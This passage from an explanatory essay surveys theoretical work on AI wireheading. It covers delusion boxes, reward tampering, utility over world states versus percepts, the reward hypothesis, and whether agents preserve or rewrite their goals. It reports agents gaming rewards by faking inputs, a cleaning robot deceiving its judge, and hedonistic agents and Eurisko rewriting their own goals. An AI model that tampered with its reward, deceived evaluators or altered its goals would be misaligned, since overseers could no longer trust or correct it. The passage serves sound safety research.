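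Reward is a special case of her proposal, because one possible utility function adds up the rewards in the history. She concludes that choosing a utility function is strictly safer than choosing rewards, but also strictly harder, since the designer has to specify it in advance. The claim that it is strictly safer is too strong, because the wider choice includes goals that are no better than reward as well as safer ones. Ring and Orseau's goal seeker, for example, has a utility function over histories and still uses the delusion box. A commenter on Heinisch's post made much the same point, asking how a designer could teach a machine that has only sensory data the difference between real and apparent utility.

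In *a utility maximizing varient of aixi*, Alex Mennen objected that such a function still covers only what the agent can see, and suggested giving each hypothesis about the environment its own utility function. Each hypothesis is a program that, when run, determines both the agent's percepts and events the agent never observes, so its utility function can take those events into account.

To value a history, the agent averages over its hypotheses:

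U(h) = Σ w(q|h) u_q(h)

Here w(q|h) is the probability that the agent assigns to program q after history h, and u_q is the utility function for that program. Suppose the history ends with an image of a won chess game. The agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it really won and an 80% chance that a delusion box produced the image. If u_q is 1 for a real win and 0 for a fake one, the history is worth 0.2.

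Mennen's proposal can't express anything that Heinisch's framework can't, because U is itself a utility function over histories. But it shows that her framework allows goals about more than appearances. A utility function over histories can score an image of a won game as a win, or it can score the image by how likely the agent is to have really won. The second kind is close to a world-state utility.

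The added practical difficulty is that the designer has to supply a utility function for each of the infinitely many programs that might describe the world. Heinisch herself said that how to recognise and describe the patterns people value is a "really hard question". In AIXI's case, the probabilities w(q|h) are also uncomputable, so a designer might be able to compute each u_q but not the combined function U.

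### What a general utility function requires

Wyeth and Hutter provide the rigorous mathematics that the forum posts lacked. They are motivated partly by safety, because they think AIXI's drive for reward would arguably lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose. They would therefore like a design that lets users specify the goal separately.

Their proof that a best policy exists requires the utility function to be continuous, since otherwise there may be no best policy. In their example, the environment gives a reward only once, the first time the agent takes a certain action. The reward at step t is 1 − 1/t, so it is 0.5 at step 2 and 0.9 at step 10. With no discounting, waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is best.

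Continuity rules out such cases by requiring that a long enough stretch of the history settle the utility to any desired accuracy. A discounted sum of bounded rewards meets this condition because late rewards hardly count. A goal such as never telling a lie fails it, because an agent that has been honest for a million steps could still lie at the next one. Such a goal may still have a best policy (here, never lying), but the theorem does not guarantee one.

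Wyeth and Hutter also have to decide how to treat hypotheses that stop producing percepts. AIXI cannot leave these out, because no algorithm can identify all of them, so its probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. For example, a hypothesis might give one percept a probability of 0.5 and the only other percept 0.3, leaving 0.2 unassigned.

One interpretation is that the missing 0.2 is the chance that the agent dies, so the designer has to give a utility to every history that breaks off. The other is that the hypothesis makes no prediction in those cases, so the agent doesn't know what comes next and the designer needs a rule for making decisions under ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the agent's real chance of death. As a rule for ignorance, they study the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities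 don't add up to 1. In effect, it assigns the missing probability to whichever continuations would be worst for the agent.

In their "perilous" environment, the agent chooses at each step between a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives the reward. Rewards at step t are weighted by 2^(−t), so an agent that always plays safe gets a total of 1. If ending the interaction means death, with no further reward, always taking the risk gives an expected total of only 2/3, so the safe policy is better.

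The agent can instead treat the ending as ignorance about what comes next and assume the worst. The only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every later step. Always taking the risk then has a value of 4/3, which makes it the better policy. The two calculations use the same hypotheses and rewards and differ only in how they treat endings.

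For ordinary AIXI, the two interpretations give the same value when the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation then yields no further reward, just as death does. Wyeth and Hutter prove this and so recover AIXI's usual value as a special case. A general utility function does not automatically give death and the worst continuation the same value, so the two interpretations can differ.

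Treating endings as ignorance also has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate both the utility function and the probabilities from below, getting closer the longer it runs, then a program can also approximate the agent's expected utility from below. If endings are treated as death, this approximation can fail, for example when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism.

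The result shows that universal agents do not need reward, but not that they would stop tampering. It covers both the reward maximiser, which uses the delusion box, and Orseau's knowledge seekers, which have little reason to use it.

The Legg–Hutter measure, Υ, scores agents by total reward. Replacing reward in the formula with any other continuous utility function gives a different scale, on which the best agent is the version of AIXI that maximises that utility. AIXI's place at the top of the Legg–Hutter scale is therefore weak evidence that intelligence as such leads to tampering, since agents that differ from AIXI only in what they maximise come top on other scales.

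### Can every goal be rewritten as reward?

A defender of the reward-based definition might reply that an agent pursuing one of these other goals is still maximising reward. According to the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a number that the agent receives. If this is true, an agent with a different goal might seem to have the same reason to tamper as any other reward maximiser.

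The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. It is trivially true if the goal is for the agent always to take a particular action in each state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a designer can then give a reward of 1 for the right action and −1 for any other. But the designer must already know the right behaviour.

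The more interesting reading takes a goal to be a set of preferences between possible outcomes. Michael Bowling and colleagues used this reading in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). They did not set out to prove or refute the hypothesis, but to find the exact conditions under which it holds. Their answer starts from four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had used to describe rational preferences:

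- Completeness: of any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which of them the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

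Continuity here concerns gambles, unlike Wyeth and Hutter's condition, which concerns histories. The first four axioms are enough to represent preferences by a utility function, but not to divide that utility into rewards for each step. For that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom about how preferences extend over time. A reward function that depends only on the current situation can capture the agent's preferences if and only if all five axioms hold.

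*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Without an extra axiom of additivity, reward may not be enough, and the agent may also need a second signal that multiplies the value of what follows. For example, an agent might value everything after a broken promise half as much. A sum of rewards that each depend only on the current step cannot apply that discount to all later steps.

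The axioms exclude some goals that people might reasonably have. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward function cannot express incomparable or incommensurable values. Values are incomparable if neither of two outcomes is better and they are not equally good, which violates completeness. They are incommensurable if no amount of one can make up for the other. Heinisch describes someone who claimed to assign infinite negative utility to every moment at which he was not alive. Such preferences violate continuity, because he would accept any finite suffering to stay alive and would never accept a small risk of death for any finite benefit.

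Results of this kind usually assume that the present state contains everything relevant about the past. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this does not apply to AIXI, which takes its whole history into account. In their setting, rewriting a goal as reward is actually easier. Take any continuous utility function over histories, and let g(h) be the lowest utility that history h could still end up with. Each further step rules out some possible futures, so g can only rise or stay the same. Now define the reward at step t as the amount by which g has just risen:

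r_t = g(h_t) − g(h_(t−1))

Over an infinite history, these rewards add up to the utility of that history minus the starting value of g, which the agent's choices cannot affect. An agent that maximises their sum therefore makes the same choices as one that maximises the original utility. If utility lies between 0 and 1, the rewards are never negative and never add up to more than 1, as Legg and Hutter require. If the goal is to win one chess game, the reward is 1 at the step where the history first guarantees a win and 0 at every other step.

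The defender is largely right that a goal can be rewritten as reward, at least for the goals that Wyeth and Hutter's theorem covers. But the rewriting determines only the size of each reward, not how the agent gets it. The agent could calculate the reward r_t itself from its history, or an outside device could calculate it and send it down a wire, as in the Legg–Hutter framework. As long as the wire works, both designs produce the same rewards and the same behaviour.

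Suppose the agent can make the wire deliver 1 without winning. An agent that receives its reward over the wire has a reason to do this, but an agent that calculates its own reward does not, because its calculation does not use the number on the wire. The second agent might still fake its other percepts, for example by showing itself a won board, if its utility function counts that as a win. This weakness comes from the utility function and is the same whether or not the function is rewritten as a sum of rewards.

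Sutton's wording refers to a number that the agent receives, but the five axioms concern only what an agent prefers. They are the conditions under which a suitable reward function exists, and a function can exist without any device that delivers its values. A proof of the reward hypothesis would therefore not prove that every intelligent agent has a reward signal it could take over.

Theorists often treat the source of the reward as a matter of convenience. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021), a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, describes one setup in which the reward is part of the percept and another in which an external function evaluates the percept and issues the reward. Putting the external function into the environment makes the two setups equivalent. Treating them as equivalent is correct for Majeed's purposes, because he assumes the reward hypothesis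 and takes an agent that optimises its reward to be doing what the designer intended. He explicitly leaves aside research on cases where this fails.

Majeed's example of a cleaning robot shows how broad the assumption is. Ideally, he writes, people should not reward a robot that cheated or damaged things while cleaning a room. But if they can't tell its result from an honest robot's, he sees no reason for them to evaluate the two differently. Under this assumption, an agent that successfully deceives its judge does not count as having failed. The assumption makes the theory simpler, but it also prevents us from using the theory to test whether reward maximisers do what their designers want.

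### How researchers use the definition in 2026

Genewein, Orseau, Wyeth and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter measure as a conceptual guide and state that their use of the score "is not literal". They use it to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, with human-level systems somewhere along it and AIXI at the end.

The working definitions for actual systems are informal. Artificial general intelligence means roughly the ability of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means, at a minimum, reliably outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Neither definition mentions reward. A system that faked a solution to the experts' problem would not have outperformed them, even if it had convinced a judge. These definitions therefore avoid the tampering problem, but they rely on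 people to recognise a real solution.

The formal part of their account still uses reward, but it describes environments in more detail than Legg and Hutter did. It divides an environment into dynamics, which determine how the state of the world changes and what the agent perceives, and a reward function, which gives a reward for each change of state and action. This resembles the separate goal system that Legg and Hutter had considered and set aside.

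The division alone does not remove the incentive to tamper, because the measure includes every computable reward function. One function might reward checkmate, and another might reward a high voltage in the chess program's reward sensor. Until the agent tampers with the sensor, both may fit everything it has seen. If the second is the true one, raising the voltage is the task, and an agent that refuses scores lower.

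But the division also allows a remedy. Genewein and colleagues worry that all computable tasks may be too broad a standard, and they consider limiting the measure to tasks "of current and future human interest". The measure could either exclude all other tasks, which would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees, or give them less weight. The same restriction could also exclude reward functions based on a sensor reading and keep those based on checkmate. Altering the simulated sensor would then earn nothing, and an agent that wasted moves on it would score lower than one that played chess. A definition based on reward can therefore count tampering as failure if whoever writes it first decides which states of the world deserve reward. A physical test based on this definition would still need a device to detect those states and report the reward to the agent.

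## Does an agent that values states of the world leave its inputs alone?

Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser, goal seeker and prediction seeker all use the delusion box, and all three compute their utility from percepts. The main argument that wireheading is an artefact is that, if this use of percepts causes the problem, an equally capable agent that computes its utility from the state of the world should have no use for the box. Hibbard made this argument in 2012 and proposed a way to build such an agent.

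No agent has direct access to the state of the world, so an agent that values such states has to judge them from its history of actions and percepts. Hibbard used his dogs to illustrate how people do this. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen and, because he couldn't hear them, that they were resting. From his mental model, he judged them to be reasonably happy. A film on television changes what he sees without changing what he believes about his dogs, because he knows that the film is make-believe.

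### From history to model to utility

Hibbard's agent first infers a model of the environment from its history. A model is a program, q, which may include chance events, and the agent picks the single program that best explains the history h:

λ(h) = the q that maximises P(h|q) ρ(q)

P(h|q) is the probability that program q would produce this history, and ρ(q) is the program's prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. AIXI, by contrast, averages over every program that fits its history.

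The agent then computes utility from the model's internal states. These are variables inside the program that help to produce the percepts but that the agent may never see, such as the whereabouts of a dog in another room. Many sequences of internal states, z, could lie behind the same history, so the agent averages over them:

u(h) = Σ P(z|h,q) u_q(h,z)

Here u_q(h,z) is the utility if the internal states really were z, and P(z|h,q) is the probability that they were.

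Mennen's proposal required a utility function for each of infinitely many programs. In Hibbard's, the designer writes one description, and the agent matches it to something in whichever program it has learned as its model. For example, the utility might be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, with a name, an address and photographs to help the agent find John Smith in its model. A computer can calculate such a utility if the model is a finite network of variables and the matching procedure always stops. No known method finds the best program, so a real agent would have to settle for a good one.

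The agent can't match the description to anything until it has a model of its environment. It therefore starts with a training phase in which its only goal is to learn about the environment, then switches to its real utility function.

### Two agents with a switch to watch

Hibbard's second example is the simpler of his two. The environment contains a switch that is either on or off. Every four steps its position is chosen again at random, so it may stay the same. The agent has a display that normally shows the switch's position, and a delusion box that can make the display show whatever the agent chooses. At each step the agent bets on the switch's next position, with utility 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one.

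During training, the agent can discover that the switch and the display are separate. If it overrides the display for a step or two and then stops, the display goes back to the switch position it showed before, so something other than the display must have stored that position.

An agent that keeps watching knows the next position for certain on three steps out of four. On the fourth step the position is random, so it wins half of those bets. Its average utility is

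3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875

An agent that leaves the delusion box on never sees the switch, so it wins only half its bets and averages 0.5. An agent does better if it keeps watching.

This compares an agent that always watches with one that never does, but there are plans in between. A single look at each new position is enough to win the next three bets, so the agent could use the box on the other three steps and still average 0.875. Its utility function gives it a reason to make the observations it needs, but does not rule out delusion the rest of the time.

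In Hibbard's other example, the environment can surprise the agent at every step. Three switches follow a fixed pattern, except that on each step one of them has a 1% chance of taking the wrong position. The agent sees two of the switches and has to match the position of the third, which copies the position that one of the visible switches had a step earlier. An agent that always watches can work this out exactly. If it uses the box for one step, it has to rely on the pattern instead, and its chance of being right on the next step falls to 0.99. If it leaves the box on for good, its chance eventually falls to 0.5. Hibbard proves that this agent will not use the box. (The later restatement in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives 0.99 as the accuracy of an agent that keeps watching, but by the book's own equations that agent is never wrong.)

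### Why a faked percept gains nothing

Hibbard concludes from the two examples that an agent maximising a model-based utility has to make its estimates of the world more accurate, and so has to keep observing. This is right for agents that bet on switches, but it is too general, because a more accurate estimate raises expected utility only if the agent can act on it.

Suppose a chess agent has just finished its last game but has not yet seen the final position. Its utility is 1 if it won and 0 otherwise, and it thinks there is a 30% chance that it won, so its expected utility is 0.3. Looking at the board would not change that expected utility, because the agent has only a 30% chance of seeing a win. Telling the delusion box to display a won board would not change it either, because the agent would see the same image whether it had won or lost, so the image is no evidence of a win. In contrast,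 a reward maximiser that could set its own reward to 1 would raise its expected score from 0.3 to 1.

The agent has no reason to fake percepts, because it knows that they are fake and they do not change its estimate. It may also have a reason to protect its real percepts, because they help it make better choices later. The chess agent has no choices left to make, so it has no such reason to protect its percepts.

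Both effects require the agent to take its own actions into account. An image of a won board looks the same whether it comes from the board or the box, so the agent can distinguish the two only by checking its record of what it told the box to do. Hibbard therefore insists that utility must depend on actions as well as observations.

The agent also has to judge possible futures consistently. If it kept only its best program and picked a new one for each imagined future, it might plan to produce evidence for a program that implied it was doing well. An agent that averages over all programs by Bayes' rule cannot gain from this, because it expects its future estimates to equal its present one on average. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* instead avoids the problem by fixing the model at a given time and using it to evaluate later histories.

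### The delusion drops out of the sum

Everitt and Hutter formalise the argument that an agent that values states of the world gains nothing by faking its inputs. They compare it to a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked whether people would enter a machine that gave them the most pleasant delusions but made them useless to the real world. A reward maximiser would enter, but an agent with the right kind of utility function over states would not.

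In their model, the agent takes one action, a, which leads to a state of the world. The state has two parts. The inner state, i, includes the chessboard and everything else outside the delusion. The delusion, d, is whatever the sensor does to the judge's reward before the agent receives it. The value of an action is

V(a) = Σ B(i,d|a) u(i,d)

where B(i,d|a) is the agent's probability that the action leads to inner state i and delusion d. Now suppose that the utility depends only on i. For each inner state, the probabilities of all the possible delusions add up to the total probability of that inner state, so

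V(a) = Σ B(i|a) u(i)

This is Theorem 22 in Everitt and Hutter's paper, with its full proof. The value no longer depends on the delusion, so two actions that lead to the same inner states with the same probabilities have the same value, whatever they do to the sensor.

Suppose a chess agent has utility 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a 60% chance of winning. Its expected utility is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Jamming its reward sensor at 1 without affecting the game would leave its expected utility at 0.2, but would raise a reward maximiser's from 0.2 to 1. If jamming the sensor takes up a move and lowers the chance of winning to 50%, the agent's expected utility falls to 0, so it will leave the sensor alone. Everitt and Hutter expect that tampering will usually lower expected utility in some way like this, so an agent with no incentive to tamper will seldom do it.

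The theorem covers only one decision and leaves out later choices for which the agent might need accurate percepts. It therefore shows that delusion gains the agent nothing, but not that delusion can harm the agent's goal. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that his model-based utility functions differ in spirit from theirs. They replied that a similar argument seems to work for both.

### A utility over states that rewards delusion

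The theorem requires the utility to ignore the delusion. It isn't enough for the utility to be a function of the state of the world, because the sensor is part of the world too. Everitt and Hutter show this with the utility function

u(i,d) = d(u′(i))

Here u′(i) is the reward the judge issues, and d(u′(i)) is the sensor's output for that reward. d(u′(i)) is a valid function of the state, but it reaches its maximum whenever the sensor is stuck at 1. An agent with this utility is equivalent to a reward maximiser.

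The same counterexample applies to Mennen's version of AIXI. Its utility function takes as input the environment's program and the agent's actions, and *a utility maximizing varient of aixi* concludes that there is "no danger of the agent wireheading". But the program and the actions together determine every reward the agent receives, so one permitted utility function is the sum of those rewards. An agent that maximises it behaves exactly as AIXI does.

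A small change to Hibbard's switch example has the same effect. If the agent bets on what the display will show instead of on the position of the switch, it can bet "on", make the box display "on" and win every time, for an average of 1 instead of 0.875. This change alone turns an agent that watches the switch into one that deludes itself, since the environment, the agent's model, its planning and the box all stay the same.

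Suppose a utility function depends only slightly on the delusion, so that for any given inner state, altering the sensor changes the utility by at most a small amount ε. Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of every action is then within ε of what it would be if the delusion had no effect on utility. With ε = 0.1, the chess agent would give up at most 0.1 of expected utility from the game in order to tamper. On a scale from −1 to 1, that is five percentage points of its chance of winning. The bound does not stop the agent from tampering. If tampering doesn't lower its expected utility from the game, even a tiny ε is reason enough to tamper, though the agent will still play nearly as well as it can.

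Everitt and Hutter suggest one way to construct such functions. The agent represents the state as a long string of bits, scores every short stretch of the string by the same rule and adds up the scores. If the delusion occupies only a small part of the string, it should have little effect on the total. This suits a designer who cares about all places equally, such as one who values a happy person the same wherever they live. It suits chess less well, because the board is also only a small part of the world. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether designers need such constructions.

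### Following the arrows from action to reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) extends the analysis to agents that make many decisions and see only part of the world. It uses causal influence diagrams, which represent actions, states, observations and rewards as points joined by arrows that show what can influence what. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward, and even then it may not have one.

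In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid and is supposed to bring the diamonds to a goal area. Its reward depends on how many diamonds appear there in its latest observation. The agent sees only four tiles at a time. It can also visit a special tile that in effect tapes a little picture of a diamond to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

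In the diagram, the intended path runs from the agent's action to the diamonds, then to the observation and the reward. The unwanted path goes through the camera instead of the diamonds. Both paths go through the observation, so cutting the link from observation to reward would remove the intended path along with the unwanted one.

Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's remedy in this setting as a reward calculated from the agent's beliefs. These beliefs summarise the agent's history, and the agent uses them to predict what will happen next. Observations still matter, but only because they keep the beliefs accurate. If an agent with a good model has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens, it believes that there is a picture on its lens, not a diamond in the goal area.

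The diagram alone does not show that this works, because an action can still affect the camera, and through it the observation, the belief and the reward. The diagram does help with a further problem, which is that the agent might tamper with the model that produces its beliefs.

The agent stores its beliefs as numbers, which the reward function interprets in a fixed way. For example, (0.9, 0.1) might mean that the agent is 90% sure the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. If further training reversed the order, the agent would store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward function would then interpret it as 90% confidence in state 2 and encourage the opposite behaviour, even though the world had not changed.

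An agent that foresees this may want to prevent changes to its model. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent designed to plan as if it would always use its present model avoids this incentive and has no reason to cause changes either. They assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

Even then, the agent's beliefs must contain the information the reward function needs. A model trained to predict observations has to keep track of the real diamonds only if they might come into view again. They might in the grid, because the agent can clear its lens by trying to add a fifth fake object. If the pictures were permanent, the model could lose track of the diamonds without predicting any worse, and the reward function would have nothing in the agent's beliefs to refer to.

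Everitt and colleagues also point out that if the agent uses the same camera to navigate, covering it stops the agent from seeing where it is going. If the reward function had a separate camera, the agent could cover that one and still see. Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser is in this position, since it overwrites its reward and leaves its other percepts alone.

A reward function can prevent tampering even if its only inputs are actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably completes the task, the function can give a reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. In the grid, that means moving up one step, moving right one step and stopping. This has little practical use, since a designer who knew the policy could program it directly. But it confirms that an agent can compute its utility from its history without having a reason to fake its percepts. A belief can't contain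 more information than the history it summarises, so any reward based on beliefs is also a function of the history. Wyeth and Hutter therefore count Hibbard's proposal as a special case of their framework.

### What the remedy requires

Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from examples and does not prove that any broad class of agents will avoid delusion. Everitt and Hutter's theorem is more general, but it assumes that the utility function is unaffected by delusion. Someone still has to write such a utility function for a model that the agent hasn't learned yet.

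How hard it is to define a model-based utility function depends on what the designer knows about the environment. In chess, the designer knows the whole environment and can define a win directly. In the physical world, the designer knows some of what the agent will find and can describe it. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, defining a model-based utility function is impossible. Hibbard argues that the alternatives are no better off in that case, because a reward signal that reliably guides the agent already represents a lot of knowledge about the environment, and so does a good goal defined by observations.

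The description must also match exactly one thing in the learned model. In the example with three switches, the description refers to the switch that the agent cannot observe. If the agent had learned a model with no hidden switch, or with two, the description would not identify a single switch, and the agent would fail or have to keep exploring until it found a match. Hibbard assumes that good matching algorithms will exist and does not discuss how they would work.

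Errors in the agent's model can also cause errors in its utility. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* grants this but notes that a bad model is dangerous for any agent. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

Hibbard's last concession is that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment, in which nothing happens by chance, can predict everything and so gains nothing from further observation. He later answers in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that our universe is not deterministic, so no agent can learn to predict it perfectly. But chance gives an agent a reason to keep observing only if it affects something the agent values and can do something about. For example, random events in a distant galaxy give a chess-playing agent no reason to watch the board.

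But an agent that left the delusion box on would not be wireheading, as defined at the start, if its utility still came from real wins. An agent that could predict a chess game perfectly might win with the box on, much as a strong player can win blindfold.

Hibbard's agent might have a wrong model of its environment. An agent that averages over many programs allows for this and has a reason to check, but Hibbard's relies on a single program and treats it as certain, so it might stop checking too early. Hibbard suggests that real-world agents should keep returning to the training goal of learning about their environment, which would reduce this risk.

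### What does the protecting?

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that whether an agent has a reason to tamper with its rewards depends on how it uses its utility function. They imagine a box inside the agent that issues rewards based on what is happening. An agent that aims for high output from the box has a reason to break into it. But the agent could instead use the box to evaluate the expected outcomes of its plans. It would then use the box as it is now to judge any plan to break into it. If the box rewards winning at chess, a plan that produced high rewards but no wins would get a low score. Following the AI safety researcher Daniel Dewey, they call such an agent an observation-utility maximiser, and they write that with this change "the problem vanishes". They add that the goal is still hard to specify, and that an agent trying to satisfy human values might change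 those values to make them easier to satisfy.

This removes the reason to take over the output of the box, but the agent can still have a reason to fake the input. Ring and Orseau's goal seeker evaluates its plans with a fixed utility function that it never tries to change. It still uses the delusion box, because the function takes observations as its input and the delusion box can supply them.

A good model of the world isn't enough either. AIXI can have an excellent model and know, after jamming its sensor, that it has lost the game. It tampers because its score depends on the reward it receives, not on who won.

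The agent is protected only if its model predicts that tampering with its percepts will not change what its utility function values. The chess agent that values a win meets this condition, because its model predicts that a picture of a won board will not change the result. The agent that bets on the display does not, because the box changes the display. An agent whose model fails to distinguish the board from its image also fails the condition, however carefully the designer words the goal.

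Given the same beliefs, planning ability and access to a delusion box, a reward maximiser has a reason to fake its inputs, but an agent that meets this condition does not. Capability alone therefore does not lead to tampering with percepts. But the condition protects only the agent's percepts. A chess agent that values a winning position might still cheat by moving the pieces while its opponent is out of the room, and it would want an accurate view of the board to do so.

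## Would such an agent keep its goal or swap it for an easier one?

A chess agent that values real wins gains nothing by faking its view of the board, but it might still swap its goal for an easier one, such as a utility function that returns 1 for every history. Whether it has a reason to swap depends on whether it judges the swap by its current utility function or the new one.

### The argument that agents protect their goals

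In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost every advanced system will protect its utility function from modification. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, he explained that "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility". If an agent that loves books came to want to burn them, it would work against its original goal, so an agent that judges this change by its present love of books will try to prevent it.

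Omohundro thought capable systems would be strongly motivated to improve their own code, because a faster algorithm improves everything an agent does from then on. But a mistake that altered the goal would also do lasting harm, so he expected such systems to study their own workings and make their goals explicit before changing anything.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency goal-content integrity. He restricts it to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. A chess agent will drop the subgoal of capturing a knight if that helps it win. Bostrom considers keeping final goals more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself need not protect any particular copy as long as some agent goes on pursuing its goal.

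Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement, tends by design to keep its goal. It can replace even its utility function, but only if it first proves that "the rewrite is useful according to the present utility function" (quoted in Hibbard). Rewriting the function to "always 1" would lead to fewer wins, so a sound machine whose present function rewards wins could never prove the change useful.

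Hibbard gives the argument mathematically in his Proposition 4. In his model, a policy takes the history and returns both the next action and the policy to use afterwards. The agent's policy, π*, picks the pair with the highest expected utility under its present utility function. Hibbard proves that π* always picks itself as its successor. Suppose that switching to another policy were strictly better after some history. Then following that policy would be better than following π* after at least one percept that could come next. But π* already makes the best choice after every history, so no other policy can beat it.

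The proof assumes a constant discount factor, an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and an agent that changes its policy only when the new one is strictly better. Hibbard finds the last assumption reasonable because an agent has no reason to spend effort modifying itself for no gain. The proposition applies whether the agent's utility depends on percepts or on states of the world.

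### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues wanted a stronger guarantee that did not depend on how an agent chooses between equally good options, and they wanted to know when the argument fails. In their model, the agent can make any change to itself at any step. A real agent would have less freedom, but if an agent with this much freedom does no harm by modifying itself, neither will a more limited one.

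They define three agents that differ in how they value the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores each future step by its present utility function, and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but foresees that any new policy it adopts will choose its later actions.

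For example, let each time step be a whole game of chess, with utility 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Let the discount factor, γ, be 0.9, so that each game counts nine tenths as much as the one before. An agent that plays honestly and wins 60% of its games has an expected total of

0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9² + … = 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6

Now suppose the agent could rewrite its utility function to always return 1. Its successor would have no reason to play well and would win only a tenth of its games. The three agents value their options as follows, counting from the first game after the rewrite.

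| Agent | Value of honest play | Value of the rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 | Keeps its goal |

Theorem 14 of Everitt and colleagues shows that it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to always select the "always 1" utility function. The utility of a single step is at most 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and this policy reaches that maximum. With γ = 0.9, even an agent that won 99% of its chess games would value honest play at 9.9 and switching to "always 1" at 10.

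Eurisko, a program that Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s, once did something similar. It could change its own rules and goals to make interesting discoveries. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, quotes Lenat's account of finding one morning that the program had shut itself off. During the night it had changed its rules so that "making no errors at all" counted as much as making productive discoveries, and it could avoid all errors by doing nothing. Eurisko was not formally a utility maximiser, but it too evaluated its inactivity by the new rules instead of the old ones.

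An ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent, because it scores both by the same utility function and predicts the same future actions for both (Theorem 15). Such an agent doesn't seek an easier goal, but it might accidentally adopt one or damage its own circuits. Everitt and colleagues note that agents are typically ignorant if their designers assume, as AIXI's did, that actions can never affect the agent itself.

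Theorem 16 shows that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will act equally well by the original utility function. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor policy that would act badly after some percept. The agent gives every percept a probability above zero, so choosing that successor has a lower expected value than keeping the first policy, and an optimal agent does not choose it. The same reasoning then applies at the next step.

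The theorem allows harmless changes, such as faster code that behaves the same way, and successors that would act badly only in situations that never arise. But it rules out harmful changes, however the agent chooses between equally good options. Hibbard's proposition shows only that an optimal agent can leave itself unmodified. An ignorant agent can do that too, but it can just as well make harmful changes to itself.

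Everitt and colleagues concede that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because they measure performance by the same utility function that the agent maximises. The comparison between the three agents is more informative, because they can start with the same beliefs and utility function, yet one seeks the rewrite, one is indifferent and one avoids it. The theorems assume that the agent knows how each of its actions would change the agent itself, which a real agent would have to learn.

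### When a change of goal serves the goal

Theorem 16 also assumes modification independence, which means that neither the agent's utility nor its percepts depend on how it has modified itself. Omohundro and Bostrom describe several cases in which an agent would change its goal, and these break the assumption.

Omohundro imagines an agent whose utility is the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. This agent wants to change the function. Bostrom gives a similar example of an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by compassion. An agent may also do better to delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never make a difference, since it can then use the memory for something else.

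Other people and agents can also give an agent a reason to change its goal. A chess agent might find opponents only if they trust it to keep its promises, so it might add promise-keeping to its final goals and let them check that it has done so. It could also come to value revenge in order to deter attackers. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) adds bargaining and resisting blackmail to the possible motives. These strategies work only if others can observe at least part of the agent's utility function.

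In the bargaining cases, the agent adopts a new goal because it expects the change to serve its present one, not because the new goal is easier to satisfy. The new goal could still be very easy. If a rival credibly promised to arrange many more wins in exchange for the agent adopting "always 1", a realistic agent that valued wins regardless of who achieved them would accept.

### Goal rewriting and the reward-based definition

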